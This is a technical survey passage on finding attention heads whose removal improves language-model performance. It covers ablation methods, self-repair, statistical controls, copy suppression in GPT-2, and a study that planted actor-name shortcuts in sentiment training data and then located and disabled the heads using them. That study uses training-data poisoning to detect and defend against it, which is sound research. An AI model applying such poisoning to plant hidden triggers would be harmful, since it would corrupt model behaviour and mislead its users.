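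The figure of 271 out of 2,000 also depends on the equal mix of right and wrong completions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the removal repaired 350 of the 1,000 wrong completions and broke 79 of the 1,000 right ones. If the model were normally right 80% of the time, removal at the same rates would repair 140 of 400 wrong completions and break about 126 of 1,600 right ones, for a net gain of only 14. The figure is also the best result from trying many different numbers of removed heads, so a fresh set of completions would probably give a smaller gain.

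### Removing a different head for each question

A head might hurt performance on some questions and help on others. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed single heads from four layers in each of four models and tested the pruned models on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems in seven subjects. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, removing one head in layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. Selection probably explains part of this gain, because the researchers chose the best head using the same problems they measured it on, and each subject has only about 70 problems on average.

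They then built SPRINT, a method that predicts which head to remove for a new question. From 1,500 training problems, it learns to represent heads and questions as vectors in the same space, so that a question lies close to the heads whose removal leads to a correct answer. To produce N answers to a new question, it takes the N nearest heads and removes a different one for each answer. On separate test problems from MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, SPRINT beat both ordinary random sampling and removing randomly chosen heads for nearly all values of N.

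The score, Pass@N, counts a question as solved if any of the N answers is correct, so it rewards variety as well as accuracy. If two altered models each answer 60% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will be right on 84% of questions. SPRINT could therefore score well by removing heads that neither help nor harm on average. Its results are evidence that removing different heads helps with different questions, but they don't identify heads that work against maths as a whole. Someone who doesn't know the correct answers would also need a way to choose among the N answers to each question.

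### Searches that need fewer runs

Nam and colleagues fit a gate to every head at once instead of removing heads one by one. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output, and gradient descent finds the gates that make the correct text most likely. They fit the gates twice, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0. They call a head interfering if its gate falls close to 0 even under pressure towards 1. Fitting takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

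They ran this ten times with different random seeds for each of four Llama models and three kinds of task. Depending on the model and task, between 13.8% and 59.2% of heads were interfering in at least one run, but at most 1.3% were interfering in all ten. Whether removing a head helps therefore depends heavily on what happens to the other heads, and a single search may return one of many possible sets. Repeating the two-stage search with new discovery questions would show whether it finds the same heads.

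Compressed sensing needs far fewer runs than a sweep. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, use it to find heads that a task depends on. Each run removes a random set of heads and records the accuracy y, which they model as

y = β₀ + Σⱼ Φⱼxⱼ + ε

where β₀ is the baseline accuracy, Φⱼ is 1 if the run removed head j and 0 otherwise, xⱼ is the effect of removing that head, and ε is noise. There are far more heads than runs, so ordinary regression has no unique solution. The researchers use Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the effects and so sets most of them to zero. This works if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

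In one comparison using Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, removing the five heads chosen after 100 runs lowered accuracy by 48.4 points. Removing the heads chosen by a full sweep of 1,024 runs lowered it by 47.9 points, and repeating the sweep after each choice, for 5,120 runs in total, increased the drop to 55.4 points. Over three random seeds, the 100-run method produced a smaller average drop of 40.6 points. On average, it found only half of the sweep's top two heads with 100 runs and two-thirds with 300.

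The method selects the most negative effects, but the most positive ones would in principle point to competing heads. These are harder to detect because they are smaller. The largest gain in the two-stage search was 13.1 points, while removing one essential head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on maths by 81 points. Bair and colleagues also scored each GSM8K run on only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 5 points, and Lasso tends to shrink small effects to zero. A search for competing heads would probably need more questions, more runs, and a way to avoid removing the essential heads. Bair and Kolter, who worked on both papers, used the full sweep when they were looking for harmful heads.

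### Why circuit searches can leave out the causes of errors

Published circuits may omit competing heads, even though they list the components that matter for a task. A circuit search looks for a small part of the model that behaves like the whole when everything outside it is ablated. If the search scores behaviour by accuracy or by the average logit difference, leaving out a competing head improves the score, so the search may exclude that head.

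*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. On the sentences about Mary and John, it compared GPT-2 small with the 26-head circuit of Wang, Variengien and colleagues and with circuits from three automated methods. Under mean ablation, the circuits matched the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The 26-head circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors. Because there are only two candidate names, it chose the correct one on the other 84.8% and so did better than the full model on these prompts.

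Rewarding correct answers cannot be the whole explanation, because the three automated searches compared the circuit's output probabilities with the model's even when the model was wrong. A circuit that corrected a mistake therefore counted as a poor match. But GPT-2 small made errors on only 135 of the 13,000 discovery prompts, so averaging divides the effect of a head that matters only on those prompts by about 100. One of the searches, ACDC, deletes a connection if doing so raises the average mismatch by less than a set threshold, so it could easily delete the connections such a head uses.

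When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Circuits can reproduce errors poorly even when errors are common. On a set of science questions, 38.4% of the discovery examples for Gemma-2 were errors, but a circuit with 1% of the connections preserved 80.3% of the correct choices and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Models often make errors when two answers have similar scores, and a small omission can then reverse the choice. Comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins narrowed the gap in several of the science-question tests, but a gap remained in every circuit for the name task.

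Zhang and colleagues recovered many of the missing errors by extending the 26-head circuit. They restored heads at particular positions in the sentence, choosing additions that reproduced the model's errors without losing many correct answers. On 26,000 new prompts, on which the model made 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points. Random extensions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and raising the score of the repeated name in the original circuit reproduced 20.4%.

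Many of the restored heads appear to act by changing what the circuit's original heads do. They pass information about the object, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", to the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. The heads that copy a name then attend more to the wrong one. Inserting the altered steering signal alone into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. Replacing the information about the object with information from "snack" restored the correct name in 107. Because this influence passes through other heads, direct logit attribution would largely miss it.

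## Ruling out false findings

A result can mislead because of luck, faulty code or the disturbance that ablation itself causes. It can also mislead because other components changed their outputs in response to the ablation, or because the score is too coarse to show what happened. No single check rules out all of these problems. For example, testing on fresh questions exposes luck but not faulty code.

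### Mistakes in the code

The output matrix of an attention layer mixes the outputs of all its heads, so no part of the resulting vector comes from just one head. Suppose two heads produce the numbers 2 and 3, and the matrix turns them into their sum, 5, and their difference, −1. Removing the first head correctly, by zeroing its 2 before the matrix is applied, leaves 3 and −3. Zeroing the sum instead leaves 0 and −1, which neither head would produce alone.

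The program that Huang audited contained this mistake, and its results barely correlated (0.057) with those of a corrected version. The comparison used a copying task, in which GPT-2 small reads four words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. The two versions' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no overlap.

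Held-out questions would not have revealed the problem, because faulty code treats every set of questions the same way, so its results can look stable. Huang's remedy is to run a few small tests before the experiment to check that the program zeroes the chosen head's slice of the input to the output matrix, leaves the rest of that input unchanged, and restores the original output when the intervention ends. Nguyen and colleagues write that they zero each head before the output matrix, which is the right place.

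### What replaces the head

Ablation always puts some value in place of the head's output, and each choice of value carries an assumption.

| Method | Replacement for the head's output | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | zero is a neutral value for this head |
| Mean ablation | the head's average output over a reference set | the average is neutral, and any constant push from the head can stay |
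| Resample ablation | the head's output on another input, drawn at random | information from an unrelated input does no harm of its own |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss | the experimenter has chosen a suitable loss |

Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two effects of replacing a head's output. Deletion removes the information that the output carried about the current input. Spoofing inserts something misleading, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one or puts them in a state that never arose in training. None of the four replacements depends on the current input, so all four delete the same information. If one changes the model's behaviour more than another, the excess comes from spoofing.

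Zero, resample and mean ablation can produce much larger effects than optimal ablation. Li and Janson measured the effect of ablating each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation.

Optimal ablation can't simply replace the other methods in a search for competing heads. Li and Janson measure how far ablation moves the model's predictions from those of the intact model, which doesn't show whether the answers improved. An experimenter could instead choose the replacement constant that gives the most correct answers, but this would amount to training a small part of the model on the task. The constant might then raise the score even if the original head did no harm.

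### How zero ablation can create an effect

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* how setting a neuron to zero can itself send a signal to later layers. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. As an invented example, suppose a neuron has the value 3 after the true statement and 1 after the false one. The midpoint, 2, favours neither verdict. Zero is twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value, so setting the neuron to zero sends an exaggerated signal for "false" whether or not the statement is true. On a test set made up mostly of false statements, this could raise accuracy and make the neuron look harmful.

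Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement value v on one scale, which they call a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the information about the verdict, and −1 inserts the partner's value. In the example, zero ablation gives a dose of −2 after the true statement and +2 after the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for a particular pair, especially if the neuron's two values are close together.

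Layer normalisation offers another way for zero ablation to mislead. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the change in the correct token's logit, when nothing but the final normalisation comes after the head, as

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δd

where S is the number that normalisation divides by before the ablation, S′ is the same number afterwards, and Δd is the change in the head's direct contribution. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so S′ is smaller than S and everything that remains gets larger. Take a correct token with a logit of 10, a head that contributes 0.3 of it, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.05. The logit changes by 0.05 × 10 − 1.05 × 0.3, or about +0.19. Removing a head that supported the right answer has raised its logit.

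Rushing and Nanda observed such rises in Pythia-160M when they zeroed a head in the last layer. For another head in that layer, they examined the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. Zero ablation shrank the divisor on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%.

Final normalisation multiplies the contributions to every token's score by the same positive factor. It can therefore widen the gap between two answers, but it can't change which one scores higher unless there are fixed bias terms. If removing a head raises the logit difference without correcting any answers, this rescaling may be the cause. Holding the normalisation divisor at its original value during the ablation shows whether it is.

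### When two forms of ablation disagree

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two by ablating individual units of language models and testing the models on grammar. The accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families, including Llama and Mistral, whose units have average activations close to zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often differ from zero. Bair and colleagues found little difference between the methods for heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the five heads most important for school-level word problems lowered accuracy by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 points under mean ablation. The disagreement in GPT-2 small, which many circuit studies use, may therefore overstate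 the problem for newer models.

A gain that appears under zero ablation but disappears under mean ablation may still be real. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes only the variation, so it keeps any constant push towards one answer, such as "frog" in the amphibian example, even if that push causes errors. An experimenter can distinguish a constant push from spoofing by subtracting only the average and leaving the variation in place. If that produces most of the gain, the head has a constant bias, but the test doesn't show whether the bias favours wrong answers or merely helps keep later layers in their normal range.

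Nguyen and colleagues used only zero ablation, so we don't know how many of their twelve gains would remain under another form of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also used zero ablation, but it repeated the main experiments with mean ablation on the grounds that there was no reason to expect zero to be neutral.

### Self-repair

Later components can hide a competing head by offsetting its removal, or make a useful head look like a competing one. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as

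self-repair = Δlogit − Δd

which is the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change one would expect from the head's direct contribution alone. The first row of the table is their own illustration, and the other two use invented numbers.

| Head's direct contribution | Expected change on removal | Actual change | Self-repair | What the experimenter sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | a useful head that looks less useful |
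| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | a competing head that looks less harmful |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | a head that writes towards the right answer but looks harmful |

In the last row, the gain is real and the head meets the definition of a competing head, but it would be wrong to conclude that the head promotes the wrong answer. Comparing the head's direct contribution with the effect of ablating it shows the mismatch. A mismatch can also arise because the head causes errors in a later head, as in the name task errors that Zhang and colleagues traced. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can freeze the later components at their original outputs, remove the head, and then unfreeze those components a few at a time.

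In 2024, Rushing and Nanda showed that self-repair also occurs outside the name task. They replaced single heads in seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, on ordinary text, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

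When a head is removed, changes in the final normalisation make up for roughly 30% of its direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda traced another part of this self-repair to neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x, the net effect is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the model appears to have repaired 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably had no single mechanism.

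Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the apparent repair is opposition that was present all along and eases when a signal weakens. In each of their four models, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the effect on the true-or-false verdict. They changed the signal in these neurons step by step and measured how later components responded. The components' contributions changed roughly in a straight line as the signal weakened, whereas contributions from backups that switched on only after a failure should have stayed flat and then risen. Lines fitted to three signal levels predicted the contributions at two other levels with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, with 52 "counterweights" opposing it and 16 reinforcing it.

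A counterweight, which opposes the main signal whichever way it points, can look like a competing head. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B reduced the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model, but when researchers pushed the main signal towards the wrong verdict, the same neuron supported the correct one by up to 3.9. Deleting a counterweight might raise the average logit difference by making confident correct answers more confident, while also removing a correction on questions where the main signal is wrong. An experimenter can check for this by measuring the gain separately on questions the intact model got right and those it got wrong.

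Most of the evidence for a single mechanism comes from one task. The researchers read the verdict from one token and chose the components for their links to words about truth. They also tested GPT-2 small on the name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined, far below the 2024 estimate, but the interventions differed. Removing a whole head shrinks the residual stream, but swapping in the signal from a matched statement may not.

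Self-repair also depends on how many heads are missing. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten Pythia-410M heads that retrieve information from the text, one after another. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more, while copy suppression weakened and had almost vanished by the tenth removal. The fall in copy suppression is consistent with existing opposition weakening. The backup heads seem to respond less directly, because they barely changed when the researchers deleted the retrieval heads' contributions only from the backup heads' inputs.

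### Scores that cannot move

Accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. As a control, Huang tested GPT-2 small on sums of two numbers from 1 to 20, and the model got all 200 wrong. Removing heads could not have lowered that score, so the lack of a drop would not show that the removed heads were irrelevant to arithmetic. On the copying task the model scored 99.5%. A head that strongly competes with copying could go unnoticed there, because removing it could correct at most one answer in 200.

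Huang therefore ranked heads by the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change even when the model's first choice stays the same. It averaged −7.44 for arithmetic (equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 1,700) and −0.83 for copying (about 44%), so both values could rise or fall.

A rise in log-probability doesn't guarantee more correct answers, so it is best to report both log-probability and accuracy. Accuracy can also mislead if the ablation changes the format of the answers. For example, a model that used to write a sentence before its number might give only the number after the ablation, and a strict scoring program would count this as better arithmetic. Reading a sample of the answers newly marked correct is an easy way to check for this.

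### The best of 672 useless heads

Suppose no head in Llama-3.2-3B has a real effect on arithmetic, but removing any one of its 672 heads flips 5% of the answers at random. With 2,000 discovery questions, that is 100 flips, each equally likely to repair an answer or break one. The net gain averages zero, with a standard deviation of √100, or 10 answers, which is a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

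The search reports the highest of 672 gains. The largest of 672 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Removing the best-scoring useless head would therefore seem to improve the model by about 1.6 points. That is more than three standard errors, which would seem convincing if that head were the only one tested.

Combining heads makes the problem worse. The three largest chance gains from removing a single useless head would be about 1.6, 1.4 and 1.3 points. If these gains simply added up, removing all three heads would appear to gain more than 4 points. Small discovery sets also add noise. Nguyen and colleagues had only 374 discovery problems for programming. With the same 5% of flips, the standard error would be 1.2 points, and the largest chance gain from removing a useless head would be about 3.6 points.

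The 5% is an assumption, and a flip rate of 20% would double all these figures. Real heads are also not independent, because a question on which the model is nearly undecided may flip whichever head is removed. This overlap makes the luckiest head's gain smaller. The calculation estimates how large a gain luck can produce on discovery questions. It doesn't apply to the gains Nguyen and colleagues report, because they froze each set before testing it on new questions.

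### Held-out data, random heads and matched layers

| Comparison | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | a gain that came from choosing the luckiest heads | faulty code, spoofing, and quirks common to both sets of questions |
| Random sets of the same number of heads | a gain that removing almost any heads would produce | a gain that most heads in the same layers would produce |
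| Random sets from the same layers | a gain that depends only on the depth of the heads | what the heads compute, and whether the gain is specific to the task |

The expected gain from a useless set of heads is zero on held-out questions, because the chance effects that favoured it on the discovery questions don't recur. This holds only if the experimenter settles on one set before testing. Trying ten sets on the held-out questions and reporting the best would turn those questions into a second discovery set.

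A comparison with random heads matters because removing heads can raise or lower a score even when those heads have no special role. Bair and colleagues removed five random heads at a time from Llama-3.1-8B. Arithmetic accuracy rose by 0.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so a gain of several points from one random set would not be unusual. Accuracy on BoolQ fell by 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues report no comparison with random heads. This is of little concern for their arithmetic gain in SmolLM3, which was 13.1 points, but a comparison would make their 6.3-point gain in Llama-3.2-3B more persuasive. Bair and colleagues' figures are only a rough guide to these results because they come from a larger model and from removing more heads.

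Huang compared the five heads chosen on the discovery questions with 1,000 random sets of five. Removing the chosen heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the correct word on held-out questions by an average of 0.412. The average for the random sets was 0.029, and none reached 0.412. For more than 5% of the random sets, removal slightly raised the log-probability on average.

Four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the network. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets that excluded the chosen heads but had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. The average effect was 0.051, and again no set matched the chosen heads. These controls took no extra runs, because Huang averaged the effects already measured for single heads. A study that removes several heads together has to remove the random heads together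 too, or it will miss interactions between them.

Chosen heads need to be compared with more than one random set of heads. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied heads that attend to relevant parts of an image in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text. They forced chosen heads to attend to the correct region or to a wrong one, and scored the difference in the probability of the right answer. Their twelve chosen sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Single random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparison with just one could have made a chosen set look excellent or worthless. None of the twelve beat its random sets convincingly.

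A second test, which stopped the heads from reading the image at all, gave a clear result. Two of the sets lowered the probability of the right answer by far more than any of 250 random sets from the same layers, at 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. Kadir and Sonntag calculate the p-value from the rank of the chosen set:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

where R is the number of random sets and b is the number that do at least as well. With 20 random sets the smallest possible value is 0.048, and with 250 it is 0.004.

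A set of heads that passes all these comparisons may still have a general effect rather than one specific to the task. Huang subtracted the heads' effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying and compared the result with random sets. In GPT-2 small, the p-value was 0.078, and a larger run planned in advance gave 0.274, so the heads' effect in that model may not be specific to copying. The same test in DistilGPT2 gave 0.001. For a competing head, the equivalent test is whether removing it helps the named task more than other tasks.

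### A checklist for reported cases

1. Did a test confirm that the code changes only the named head, before the output matrix mixes the heads together?
2. Does the gain appear under both zero and mean ablation? If only zero ablation produces it, did the researchers check whether the head adds a constant push?
3. Does the head's direct contribution favour the wrong answer? If it doesn't, do the researchers show which later components turn its removal into a gain?
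4. Could the score have moved in either direction, and do accuracy and log-probability agree?
5. How many heads and combinations did the search try, and does the reported gain come from questions that played no part in the choice?
6. How many answers did the removal repair and how many did it break?
7. Does the gain exceed that of at least a hundred random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, on the same questions?
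8. What happened on other tasks where the model's score had room to fall?

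## Working out what a harmful head is for

A gain that passes all these checks may still not show what the removed head does. Two cases in GPT-2 small show how researchers can find out. One is copy suppression by head 10.7. In the other, researchers trained the model to associate actors' names with good or bad movie reviews, then looked for the heads that read the names.

### Heads that write against the right name

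In the sentence about Mary and John, three heads copy the right name by attending to "Mary" and raising its score. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads.

To find out whether the heads treat all names this way, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single name. They multiplied the vector at the name's position after the first MLP by the weights that determine the head's output, then used the result to score every token in the vocabulary. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for the three copying heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers reversed the sign of the output to test for suppression, the name was in the top five 98% of the time for the two negative heads and 12% for an average head.

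This describes what the heads write, but not why they attend to "Mary". One clue is that their opposition depends on the copying. When the researchers removed the three copying heads, both negative heads opposed the right name less strongly, and head 10.7's contribution became positive.

### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues explained this dependence by studying head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training data. They describe copy suppression in three steps, here for the text "All's fair in love and":

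1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

In a blog post about the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that without head 10.7 the model continues with "love and love". The same three steps explain the head's effect on the name task. The copying heads predict "Mary", "Mary" appears earlier in the text, and head 10.7 lowers its score, although in this case "Mary" is the right answer.

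To see how often the head does this, the researchers sampled from the 5% of completions it affected most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, one token was among the model's ten most likely predictions before head 10.7, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. In a sentence about "easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", for example, the head lowered the score of a second "Adobe" and so favoured "passwords".

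### Evidence from the weights

A sample of the strongest cases may not be typical, so McDougall and colleagues also checked the whole vocabulary by examining the weights that determine what the head writes and where it attends.

For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, researchers calculated how the head would change all the scores if it attended only to that token. In 84.70% of cases, the token's own score was among the ten that fell furthest. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

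To study where the head attends, the researchers gave it an input that represented a prediction of a single token and compared its attention scores for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest score went to the predicted token. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the head might have been looking for repeats of the current word. To test this, they replaced the predicted token with the model's early representation of an input token, and the match was much weaker.

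An intervention on the name task supports the same account. When the researchers replaced the signal from the copying heads with one from sentences about unrelated names, heads 10.7 and 11.10 no longer attended much more to the right name. The average difference in attention between the two names was 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10.

### Keeping only copy suppression

The weights show that head 10.7 can suppress copies, but not how much of its effect comes from doing so. To measure this, the researchers deleted everything the head did except copy suppression and checked how much of its effect remained.

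The ablation keeps the contributions to the head's output from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model most strongly predicts will come next, and replaces the others with averages. It then reduces each remaining contribution to the part that lowers the score of the token it came from. After "All's fair in love and", the head's remaining effect is mostly to lower the score of "love".

The researchers compared predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They defined

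effect explained = 1 − D_preserving / D_mean

where D_preserving is the average divergence from the intact model's predictions after this ablation, and D_mean is the average divergence after mean ablation of the head's direct contribution. The result was 76.9%. In the 1% of completions where mean ablation changed the predictions most, it was 88.1%.

Head 10.7's score of 76.9% was the highest, but the same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. The score is based on KL divergence, which gives little weight to changes in the probabilities of tokens that were already unlikely. When the researchers used loss instead, copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's average effect but only 45% of the absolute changes on individual completions.

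McDougall and colleagues could also only partly explain why the head attends to a particular token, which they call the main limitation of their work. When they recalculated its attention using only the directions that represent predicted tokens, they recovered 25% of its effect. This rose to 61% when they included related words, such as plurals, and fitted an adjustment for each token. The head therefore also responds to information in the residual stream that the three-step description leaves out.

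### Harmful on a task, useful on average

A head can lower the probability of many correct answers and still reduce the average loss, because confident mistakes add so much to the loss. In the invented example below, each text has only two possible next words, and the head lowers the logit of the copied word by 2 in both texts.

| Text (invented numbers) | Copied word | Logit difference without head | Logit difference with head | Loss without head | Loss with head |
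|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All's fair in love and" | "love" (wrong) | −1 | +1 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| "… John gave a drink to" | "Mary" (right) | +4 | +2 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The head improves the prediction by 1.00 on the first text and worsens it by 0.11 on the second, so one corrected mistake makes up for about nine weakened right answers. In a test with only texts like the second, the head would look purely harmful.

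On OpenWebText, replacing head 10.7's direct contribution with its average raised the loss by 0.0102 from about 3.03, equivalent to a 1% drop in the typical probability of the correct next token. Yet McDougall and colleagues found that the head harmed almost as many completions as it helped. Most heads in the last three layers had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 were harmful on the majority, although they helped on average. For almost any late head, an investigator could therefore build a task on which it looks like a competing head.

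Head 10.7 also reduces the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. This fits the earlier suggestion that the negative heads hedge, but McDougall and colleagues caution that the effect could be incidental. A head's function in the finished model may differ from the reason it formed. *Copying Before Suppression* traces how suppression develops in Pythia models, where it appears after copying.

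### Names taken from narrow tasks

A head studied on only one task can get a misleadingly specific name. Other researchers had found "anti-induction" heads, which lower the score of a word that would complete a repeated phrase. After "Barack Obama … Barack", for example, such a head lowers the score of "Obama". McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several families of models on this behaviour and on suppressing the right name in the name task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. Copy suppression can account for both behaviours, even though they look like separate skills.

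*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) raises the same problem for prompts that contain a false statement, where the model can either repeat the falsehood or recall the fact. Earlier work had credited some heads, including 10.7, with supporting the fact by suppressing the false word. The paper suggests that these heads may suppress copying in general, in which case they should also suppress a true statement in the prompt. The same behavior in head 10.7 would then help the model when the prompt is false and hurt it when the prompt contains the right answer.

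### A shortcut planted on purpose

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut in the training data, so they knew which cue to look for. They trained GPT-2 to label short excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and added one actor's name to a few positive reviews only and another's to a few negative reviews only. In the main experiments, this changed 0.3% of the training reviews, or about 72. They then tested the model on roughly 10,000 new reviews, each with its original name, with the first planted name and with the second.

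A planted name that pointed to the wrong label lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by 71.6 points, and the model relied on the names almost completely.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching on 200 positive reviews that contained the name linked to negative ones. They took the replacement outputs from the same reviews with that name swapped for a random one of the same length. In the model they examined most closely, head 11.2 had the largest effect on the label, followed by 10.10 and 10.6, and they called these Label Heads. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed more strongly towards the associated label.

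No MLP had much direct effect on the label, but the MLPs, especially the first, strongly affected what the Label Heads read from the name. Eshuijs and colleagues concluded that the MLPs add information about the actor at the position of the name, and the heads move it to the end of the prompt as evidence for a label.

They tested this by inserting only the signal along that route, from the first MLP through the Label Heads to the output, into reviews with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the review contained the name linked to negative reviews. The route reproduced 57% of the drop, and other parts of the model presumably contributed the rest.

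All three Label Heads have the same numbers as heads that Wang and colleagues found copying names in GPT-2 small after removing the main copying heads. Training on reviews may have adapted heads that already read names, though neither study tested this. Models trained with other actors, or with more or fewer planted names, relied on partly different heads.

### A label before the end of the review

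In GPT-2, the vector at each token's position depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the excerpt "Excitedly I begin watching the movie starring Morgan Freeman but I dozed off immediately", the vector at "Freeman" therefore cannot contain anything about "dozed off". If a head reads that vector and writes "positive", it is passing on a sentiment computed from only the first part of the review.

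Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision. "Decision" is a little strong, because the head's output is only one contribution to the final score. Even with the name linked to negative reviews, the model labelled 62.9% of positive reviews correctly.

Their method for finding the source of such a judgement is Head-based Token Attribution. It first selects the heads whose output at the last position changes the logit difference between the two labels by more than a threshold. It then gives each token i in the prompt a score:

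HTA(i) = Σₕ aₕ(i) · [u(negative) − u(positive)] · wₕ(i)

The sum runs over the selected heads, aₕ(i) is the share of attention that head h gives to token i from the last position, and wₕ(i) is what the head would write if it attended only to that token. As before, u is the direction for each answer. A positive score means the token pushes the model towards "negative". The example below uses invented numbers for a single head.

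| Token (invented numbers) | Attention | Push towards "negative" if fully attended | HTA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sandler" | 0.5 | +4 | +2.0 |
| "loved" | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 |
| comma | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Attention alone would make the comma look nearly as important as the name, but the second factor shows that the head gets no information about the label from the comma. Calculating the scores takes one run of the model and no gradients.

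In the researchers' tests, the scores separated planted names from random ones. They also identified a cue the researchers had not planted. In a review containing the rating "4/10", the "10" scored high because the rating is complete only at that point.

A high score doesn't prove that a token is a shortcut. A full stop can accumulate information from the whole sentence before it, so a head that attends to the full stop may be using legitimate information about the review. Head-based Token Attribution shows which tokens a head got the label from, but the experimenter still has to change the suspected cue to test whether the label depends on it.

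### Switching off the Label Heads

Eshuijs and colleagues then disabled the Label Heads. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Review | Name in the review | Heads on | Heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | original | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive | linked to positive reviews | 97.7 | 89.4 |
| Positive | linked to negative reviews | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Negative | original | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Negative | linked to positive reviews | 31.6 | 61.8 |
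| Negative | linked to negative reviews | 88.7 | 74.8 |

Without these heads, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points compared with the original name, down from 30. Most of the remaining drop came from negative reviews that contained the name linked to positive reviews. Accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point, so the model could still classify reviews without these heads, and the gain did not come from a general improvement in reading them.

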